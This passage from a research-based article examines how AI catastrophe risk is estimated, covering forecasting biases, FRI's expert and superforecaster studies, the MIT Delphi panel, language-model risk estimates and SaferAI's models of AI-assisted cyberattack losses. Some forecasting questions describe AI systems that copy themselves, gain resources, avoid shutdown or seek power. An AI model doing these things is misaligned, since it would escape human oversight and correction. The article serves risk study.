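In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the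 suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high even though the suspension is part of both scenarios.

The gap was smaller for a question about oil. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices a probability of 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices. In their other problems, adding a cause or motive tended to raise the estimate when it explained the outcome well, seemed fairly likely, and would not have occurred to people unprompted.

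No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of a question. The result also doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Those who saw the longer version may have been swayed by a good story, or those who saw the shorter one may have overlooked the most plausible way for relations to break down. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and cautioned that the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

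They did find ways to reduce the errors. They asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher.

| How they asked the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages, original version | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
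| Number of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Number of men out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

This is good evidence that people give more consistent estimates when they estimate the parts before the whole and when they are asked about 100 cases instead of a percentage, but it doesn't show that those estimates are more accurate. A student who thought that 2 men in 100 had had a heart attack, and that 1 of those 2 was over 55, would pass the test even if the real numbers were ten times higher.

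### Splitting one outcome into several

In the car experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when the researchers split it into two, although the two branches together covered the same causes.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later explained such results with support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Naming the cases that an event includes, which they called unpacking, usually raises its judged probability. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident". The longer description may remind people of cases they had forgotten or make known cases more prominent.

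*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. The researchers gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the longer one.

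In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the total should be 100%. Every group's estimate for its outcome was also higher than the rates in the medical literature, so this is one of the few results here about accuracy as well as consistency.

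When there were only two options, the estimates added up to almost 100%. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, those who estimated the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay averaged 78%, and those who estimated his chance of dying averaged 21%. This is a reason to prefer yes-or-no branch points in event trees to ones with many named outcomes. Yes-or-no branch points don't remove the problem, because the analyst still chooses how much detail to give each side. "Containment fails through stolen passwords, a software flaw or a careless employee" will probably get a higher probability than "containment fails".

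Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% said they would, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious possibilities.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described a similar effect in scenario exercises he ran with experts. As the experts imagined more ways the future could go, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. Organisations often use such exercises to make people more open-minded, but even when this works, people can be left with probabilities that can't all be right.

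### Long chains and long lists

People who judge a whole scenario directly tend to give it a higher probability than their estimates for its steps imply. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments in which people gave two events together a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for the two steps. They also warn that people who rely on scenarios tend to judge outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, as more likely than equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

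A tree replaces that direct judgement with arithmetic. If people commit the multiple-stage fallacy and judge each step on its own, the result errs in the opposite direction. Suppose each of five steps has an 80% chance when judged alone, but each step after the first has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the 80% figures gives 33%, but the correct answer is 52%.

None of these experiments directly tested whether people make this mistake in a long chain. The closest evidence comes from Tetlock's study of how experts changed their minds after real events surprised them. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that Tetlock compared how far each expert's beliefs moved with how far the expert's own earlier probabilities required them to move. The more flexible thinkers, called foxes, moved about 59% of the required distance, while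 the hedgehogs, who were more committed to a single theory, moved 19%. If experts adjust this little after a real surprise, they may well adjust too little when they only have to suppose one for a tree. This gives some indirect support to Yudkowsky's objection.

The evidence that the probabilities on a long list add up to too much is more direct, since the Tel Aviv doctors' total was 64% too large. Suppose an analyst lists ten ways an AI catastrophe could happen, no two of which can happen together, and each really has a 3% chance. The total should be 30%, but if the analyst overestimated each chance by 64%, it would be 49%.

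Many trees contain both long chains and long lists. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much from the final number.

### Very confident estimates

Estimates near 0% or 100% have a large effect on a tree, and people are often too sure of them. In one of the experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to 1 or higher. A second group first had a 20-minute lesson on probability and odds. It did somewhat better, but was still right on only 83% of the answers to which it gave odds of 50 to 1 or more.

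In the invented example of the company with AI agents, staff who know about an unauthorised action fail to contain it 2% of the time. Someone who gives that figure is offering odds of about 50 to 1 that containment works. If the true failure rate were 10%, unauthorised actions would reach a critical service about once in 18 years instead of once in 33.

Experts are also overconfident when they give ranges. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the actual height. None of the seven ranges contained it. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study set its ranges using a procedure that had produced a high degree of overconfidence in experiments. In 1978 a review committee said it was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

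The wording of a question also affects estimates of small probabilities. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which four groups estimated how often various illnesses kill the people who have them. This is a conditional probability, like those an analyst puts on the branches of a tree. One group estimated deaths per 100,000 patients, another estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies, and the other two worked from a given number of patients or deaths. Converted to the same scale, the average answers for diabetes ranged from 52 to 5,666 deaths per 100,000, while the actual figure was 800. An analyst who asks for a small probability in only one way won't see how much the answer depends on the wording.

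### Choices that have experimental support

The health survey experiment directly supports asking for the parts first and asking about numbers of cases. The case for including a branch for unlisted causes is weaker, because people still assign it too little probability. The Stanford experiment suggests addressing this by naming as many specific causes as possible before anyone estimates what is left over. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described at the same level of detail. This also helps with the opposite problem, where an analyst describes the routes to catastrophe in detail and the routes to safety in a phrase.

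Checking that probabilities add up to 100% reliably exposes inconsistent estimates, but doesn't show how to fix them. Dividing each of the Tel Aviv doctors' figures by 1.64 would bring the total to 100%, which would be the right correction only if they had overestimated every outcome in the same proportion. A total of 100% also doesn't prove that the list is complete, since the students who saw shortened trees had totals of 100% too.

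Estimating the final outcome separately makes sense because direct and calculated estimates tend to err in different directions. If someone multiplies the steps to get 5% but would have answered 30% when asked directly, at least one number should be rechecked. They should write down the direct estimate before multiplying, since it is easy to adjust one to match the other afterwards. These experiments don't show whether averaging the two would bring people closer to the truth.

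Testing whether removing contradictions makes a forecast more accurate requires questions with known outcomes. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year. Some learned probabilistic reasoning. Others learned to develop scenarios, which included making the options add up to 100%, questioning assumptions and considering the best and worst cases. Collins calls the training a rare exception, because there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions. Since the scenario training combined several techniques, researchers can't tell from the results how much the 100% rule contributed. They also can't score forecasts of AI catastrophe this way while the outcome is unknown, so a team that removes the contradictions from its tree can't tell whether its total has become more accurate.

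## Trees filled in by forecasters and expert panels

A modeller working alone has to choose both the branches of a tree and their probabilities. A group can help with both, since specialists may think of events that the modeller would miss, and people with good forecasting records may estimate the probabilities better. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, has tried this for AI catastrophe in several projects since 2022.

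### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for near-term events that would change people's forecasts of a distant one. The distant event was human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Their method had four steps:

1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would raise their estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The usual interview covered three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and each later event assumed the earlier ones.
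2. Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer. One asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or restrict people in one of several similar ways.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers to help choose a shortlist of 13, which included two questions from a public forecasting site.
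4. The same eight people spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts did the same for three or six questions each.

The forecasters didn't have to estimate the chance of extinction if the event didn't happen, because their other answers determine it. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of the event at 20%, and would raise the chance of extinction to 30% if the event happened. The chance of extinction if it doesn't happen must then be 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

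The events in a conditional tree don't have to cause the outcome. One shortlisted event was revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubling every two years until 2030. Fast growth might raise someone's estimate of the risk only because it is a sign that powerful AI is near. So a government can't assume that preventing a highly ranked event would reduce the risk, as it could if the event were a step in an event tree.

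### The value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the events by value of information, which measures how much uncertainty about the final outcome a person expects to lose by learning whether the event happened. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the formula in this form, with slightly different symbols:

*VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]*

Here *p* is the current probability of the final outcome, *q* is the probability of the event, and *p₁* and *p₀* are the probabilities of the outcome with and without the event. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certainty and 1 for a 50% chance:

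*H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)*

In the example above, the forecaster starts at 10%, which has an entropy of 0.469. If the event happens, the estimate rises to 30% and the entropy to 0.881, so the forecaster is less certain. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to 5% and the entropy to 0.286. The weighted average of the two entropies is 0.405, so the value of information is 0.469 − 0.405, or about 0.064.

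Learning the outcome itself would give the maximum possible gain, 0.469. The event is worth about 14% of that maximum. McCaslin and colleagues report their results as this percentage so that they can compare someone whose initial probability is 0.1% with someone whose initial probability is 20%.

A dramatic event can get a low score if it is very unlikely. If an event had a 0.1% chance and would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 10% to 90%, it would score only about 0.5% of the maximum. That makes sense for choosing which questions to forecast, but a safety team should still plan for such an event.

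### Which events ranked highest

The table gives the average value of information for seven of the events, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally causes over a million deaths and the global response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
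| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
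| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The experts in this survey gave extinction an average probability of 16.8%, while the superforecasters gave it 0.25%. Most of the superforecasters' top events involved visible harm or a new means of causing it. The experts learned more from whether alignment had succeeded.

The exact order of the events means little. One superforecaster gave the restrictions on voting, movement and money a 0.5% chance, but said they would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That made the event worth 25% of the maximum for that person, while the average for the other seven was about 0.5% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the superforecasters' 2030 events. Only four to six experts answered each question.

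The shortlist may also have left out good questions. Five people who knew the experts' views well predicted poorly which questions the experts would find useful. As a check, the researchers had picked one of the low-scoring questions at random, about AI systems buying goods on their own, and it came second among the experts' 2030 events.

McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. However, the comparison favours their method, because the same eight superforecasters had helped to screen the 75 questions, whereas the researchers chose the other questions by popularity. Ten of the project's questions have been open to the public since August 2024 in *Conditional Trees* (2024), on the online forecasting platform Metaculus.

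All these results depend on people predicting how they would react to news. The experts in Tetlock's study changed their minds less than their own earlier probabilities required, so a forecaster who expects to move from 0.1% to 10% may not. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

Dai and colleagues measured real changes of opinion instead. They asked eight language models to propose intermediate questions for 293 events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. They compared the average price in the 24 hours before each answer became known with the average in the 24 hours after. Three leading models narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker models did not clearly beat it. McCaslin and colleagues had hoped language models could replace some of their slow and expensive interviews, but these results suggest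 the models were not yet good at choosing the questions, at least for events that resolve within a month.

### Averaging several people's trees

Ranking events one at a time doesn't produce a full tree, because the events may be related. McCaslin and colleagues therefore chose four high-scoring events and asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of them happening or not. Each person's probabilities had to add up to 100%. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its earlier level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

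The starting estimate in this exercise was 0.94%, up from the same group's average of 0.25% about seven months earlier. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%. The averaging method may also have contributed to the increase. The researchers averaged the probability of each combination, separately averaged the chance of extinction given that combination, and then multiplied the two averages.

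Averaging a panel's answers at each branch and then multiplying the averages can produce a total that nobody on the panel believes. Suppose extinction can happen only after a particular event. Ann thinks the event has a 50% chance but could never lead to extinction, so her total is 0%. Ben thinks the event has a 1% chance and would lead to extinction 10% of the time, so his total is 0.1%. The average chance of the event is 25.5% and the average chance of extinction given the event is 5%. Multiplying these gives about 1.3%, more than ten times Ben's total. Calculating each person's total first and then averaging gives 0.05%. Anyone who builds an event tree from a panel's answers should calculate the total both ways.

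### An adversarial collaboration

FRI had already found a large gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI risk. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months forecasting threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

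Critics suggested that the groups had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, FRI tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, whom staff at the project's funder and others had recommended. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views.

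The participants forecast an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The researchers had recruited people because they strongly disagreed, so the result doesn't show how a more typical group would respond.

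Participants and staff suggested about 250 "cruxes", events whose outcome would change someone's forecast. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, so a positive finding would worry them. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

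The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. Economic effects and most advances in AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups, though they get much of the public attention.

Differences over the timing and severity of harm were more revealing. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The groups gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. A sceptic in this project could therefore be quite pessimistic about AI, but expect any disaster to come much later or leave many survivors.

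These answers also show where most of the project's superforecasters would disagree with Carlsmith. The sceptics accepted something similar to his first premise, that advanced, planning AI systems become feasible. They gave a median 90% chance that AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The first two disagreements correspond roughly to premises 3 and 5, on which Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues turned premise 1 into a question that can be resolved by asking whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that the kind of system it describes exists.

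The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2026 survey of 29 scholars who had completed one, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% called the matter complicated. Those scholars could run new experiments on their disagreements, which isn't possible for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

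### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

FRI collected these estimates before or soon after the release of GPT-4, so they now mainly record what people thought at that time. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that one of its systems had reached the gold-medal standard. FRI reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

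The low estimates of catastrophe were not necessarily wrong by a similar amount. Most sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, and rated most capability milestones as weak evidence about extinction. Fast progress does more to weaken one of their reasons for doubt, that the world usually changes slowly. Someone who expected AI to overtake human influence in 2450 partly for that reason should now reconsider both the date and the risk before 2100.

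### Forecasting the effects of policies

A tree can also help compare policies if forecasters estimate the probability of a branch with and without each policy. In spring 2023, Metaculus tried this at a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development.

The organisers began with four possible states of the world in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced, whether one developer or many led, and whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed. Experts named developments that could push the world towards each state. The organisers matched the twenty or so most important developments with possible US government policies and agreements between laboratories, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then estimated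 the probabilities.

On one question, the median chance of more than ten developers being at the forefront of AI in 2030 was either 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. A developer counted as at the forefront if the computing power used in its largest training run was within a factor of ten of that used in the run that first produced transformative AI. The 17-point difference is an estimate of the policy's effect on the number of developers. To estimate its effect on the risk, a government would also need the chance of catastrophe with many developers and with few.

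About 20 people attended, but each question got only five or six answers on average, so one person could move a median noticeably. Metaculus described the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them.

The states of the world can also go out of date. In one team's story, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the scandal leads to an international treaty that limits training runs. In the story, China has not by then trained a language model as good as GPT-4, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models better than the original GPT-4 by early 2025. Any estimate of the treaty's effects that relied on China being behind GPT-4 would need redoing.

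### The MIT Delphi study

Larger panels reduce the influence of any one expert. They are often run as Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and then revise their answers. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published one in June 2026, with 272 experts from 37 countries. According to IDM, an Australian trade publication, the panel completed three rounds in late 2025 and judged 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons and cyberattacks.

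The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts expected cost-effective mitigations to lower all 24 probabilities, but none to below 5%. Five stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

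The study's financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Hurricane Katrina would have passed it. A 10% chance of passing one of the study's three thresholds could therefore come mostly from the chance of large economic losses, so it is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

The 18 probabilities also can't be added, because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always happened together. Judging 24 risks separately may also inflate the total, as it did for the Tel Aviv doctors.

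Showing experts one another's reasoning can correct mistakes, but it also makes their final answers less independent. The panel did not agree on priorities. When each expert named their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8% of the lists.

### Asking language models

Human experts are expensive and hard to find, so some researchers want to know whether language models could stand in for them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records interest in testing this idea and concern that little evidence supports it.

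In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
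| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models agree far more closely than the researchers do, but this is weak evidence that 10% is right. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes published estimates of this risk. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also adjust how their models answer sensitive questions, often by similar methods. This shared training creates the same common-cause problem as a shared defect.

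Statisticians can estimate how much a shared source of error reduces the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), averaging all 241 would be about as informative as averaging two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, the average would be only slightly more informative than a single model.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that more capable models understand AI's abilities better, but the pattern isn't enough to establish this, and price is a rough measure of capability. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but didn't give higher estimates. A good test would be to train a model without any published estimates and see whether it still gives 10%.

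### Comparing the headline figures

News reports often put figures like these side by side, although the respondents differ and the definitions differ even more. *IDM*, for example, mentions the 2022 tournament's 3% alongside the MIT results, but 3% was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

| Source and date of the estimates | Respondents | End state | By | Probability |
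|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | 2100 | Medians 3%; 0.38% |
| FRI adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned; 11 sceptics | Extinction or a million-year collapse, because of AI | 2100 | Medians 20%; 0.12% |
| FRI conditional trees, 2023 | 11 experts; 8 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | 2100 | Means 16.8%; 0.25% |
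| AI researchers' survey, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| MIT Delphi study, 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Kauk, 2026 | 241 language models | Same as the researchers' survey | No date | Median 10% |

The fairest comparisons are between groups that answered the same question in the same project, such as the experts and superforecasters in the tournament. The researchers and the language models also answered the same question, though three years apart. The MIT figures can't be compared with any of the others, because they cover much smaller harms and a period of about five years. An estimate with no end date can't be compared with one for 2100 either, because it may include disasters after 2100.

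The tournament and the conditional trees used the same end state and date, but the tournament's headline figures are medians, while those from the conditional trees are means. A few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median. The AI researchers' survey answers, for example, have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Who makes an estimate can affect it more than how the outcome is defined. Extinction or collapse can't be less likely than extinction alone, yet the sceptics in the collaboration gave the broader outcome a 0.12% chance, while the tournament's superforecasters gave extinction a 0.38% chance. FRI had recruited the sceptics from tournament participants whose estimates of extinction were below 1%. The eight superforecasters in the conditional trees study had also taken part in the collaboration, so their low average largely repeats the same people's opinion and does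 little to confirm it.

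## Risk models that link capability tests to harm

A company about to release an AI model wants to know how much harm the model could add, given its scores on a set of tests. Companies' safety policies usually name a test result that triggers extra safeguards, but they don't estimate the harm above or below that point. Several research groups have tried to estimate that harm by linking each step of a scenario to something measurable.

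### Six steps from a test score to a loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-step method developed at SaferAI by modelling cyberattacks.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. The actors range over five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Their lists give 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and prefer attacks that have been common or that AI is likely to make easier. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, but they think this bias may be justified because their models look only 12 months ahead.

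They then break each scenario into four factors:

*expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The first two give the frequency of attempted attacks, the initiating event. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of conditional probabilities, one for each step. The team splits a step into smaller parts until an expert can estimate each one, but stops splitting if good data exist for the whole step and not for its parts.

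The third step is to set a baseline, which is the damage expected if attackers had no useful AI. The team bases this mostly on historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews each model. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that one expert could spot false figures, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, because they can't happen without AI.

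In the fourth step, the team chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that give indirect evidence about a factor in the model. The team uses benchmarks as indicators. These are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and cover only the systems tested, which newer systems soon replace. A suitable benchmark has realistic tasks that the team can rank by difficulty, including some that the best systems can't yet do.

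The fifth step connects the benchmark to the model through expert elicitation. The team picks a task and asks experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve that task, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but nothing harder. Experts answer this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test score to risk. They follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of Delphi study with a group discussion between two rounds of estimates. For each task, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.

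Finally, the team fits a probability distribution to each answer and combines them. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, a stretched beta distribution with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is

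*(a + 4m + b) / 6*

If the most likely number of attackers is 20 and the range is 10 to 90, the average is 30 rather than 20, because the range extends much further above 20 than below it.

In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This avoids the misleading totals that can come from averaging the panel's answers branch by branch.

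The next table uses invented numbers to show how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 |
| Expected damage a year | $10 million | $45 million | × 4.5 |

The total more than quadruples even though no single factor more than doubles. A company that looked only at the chance of success would miss over half of the increase.

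The simulation produces a range for the average yearly damage, not for the damage in any one year, so unlike Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare, very large ones. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm. They recommend modelling such events separately, which anyone using the method for catastrophes would have to do first.

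### Nine models of cyberattacks

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, including phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks on small and large firms, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states. It measures harm in all nine as economic loss. The study tests the method in a field that has some records, but it does not estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

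The study uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The study compares three levels of AI: no AI that is useful to attackers, the best AI as of October 2025, and a system that reliably completes every task in both benchmarks. It uses scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench for the middle level. AI has advanced since, so the results for that level describe older systems.

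In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. They were higher still with a system that could complete every task. Phishing by hobbyists showed the largest increase at the 2025 level. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

AI can raise each of the four factors, and none of them was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. The team compared the factors using Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among its causes. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. In the invented example, the higher chance of success accounts for 46% of the rise, the extra attackers for 27%, the extra damage for 15% and the extra attempts for 12%.

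Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. One explanation is that AI tools of that time would have slowed down or misled skilled attackers. The falls could also be a statistical artifact, because the team used a language model in place of experts in most scenarios, and it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If the most likely value stays at 20 but the range shrinks from 10–90 to 10–30, the average falls from 30 to 20. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces these risks, and the same effect may have hidden part of the increase in other scenarios.

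The range of possible losses widened in almost every scenario as AI became more capable, and all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond with better defences. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimated losses.

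### Human and simulated experts

The researchers used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. This scenario has ten factors. With five benchmark tasks for each factor, an expert might have to make 50 estimates and then reconsider them in a second round. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

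For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity experts, giving each a background and way of thinking. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, which allows a direct comparison.

| Estimate | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Chance of success at each step | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
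| Attackers, attempts and damage | Up to 70% lower |
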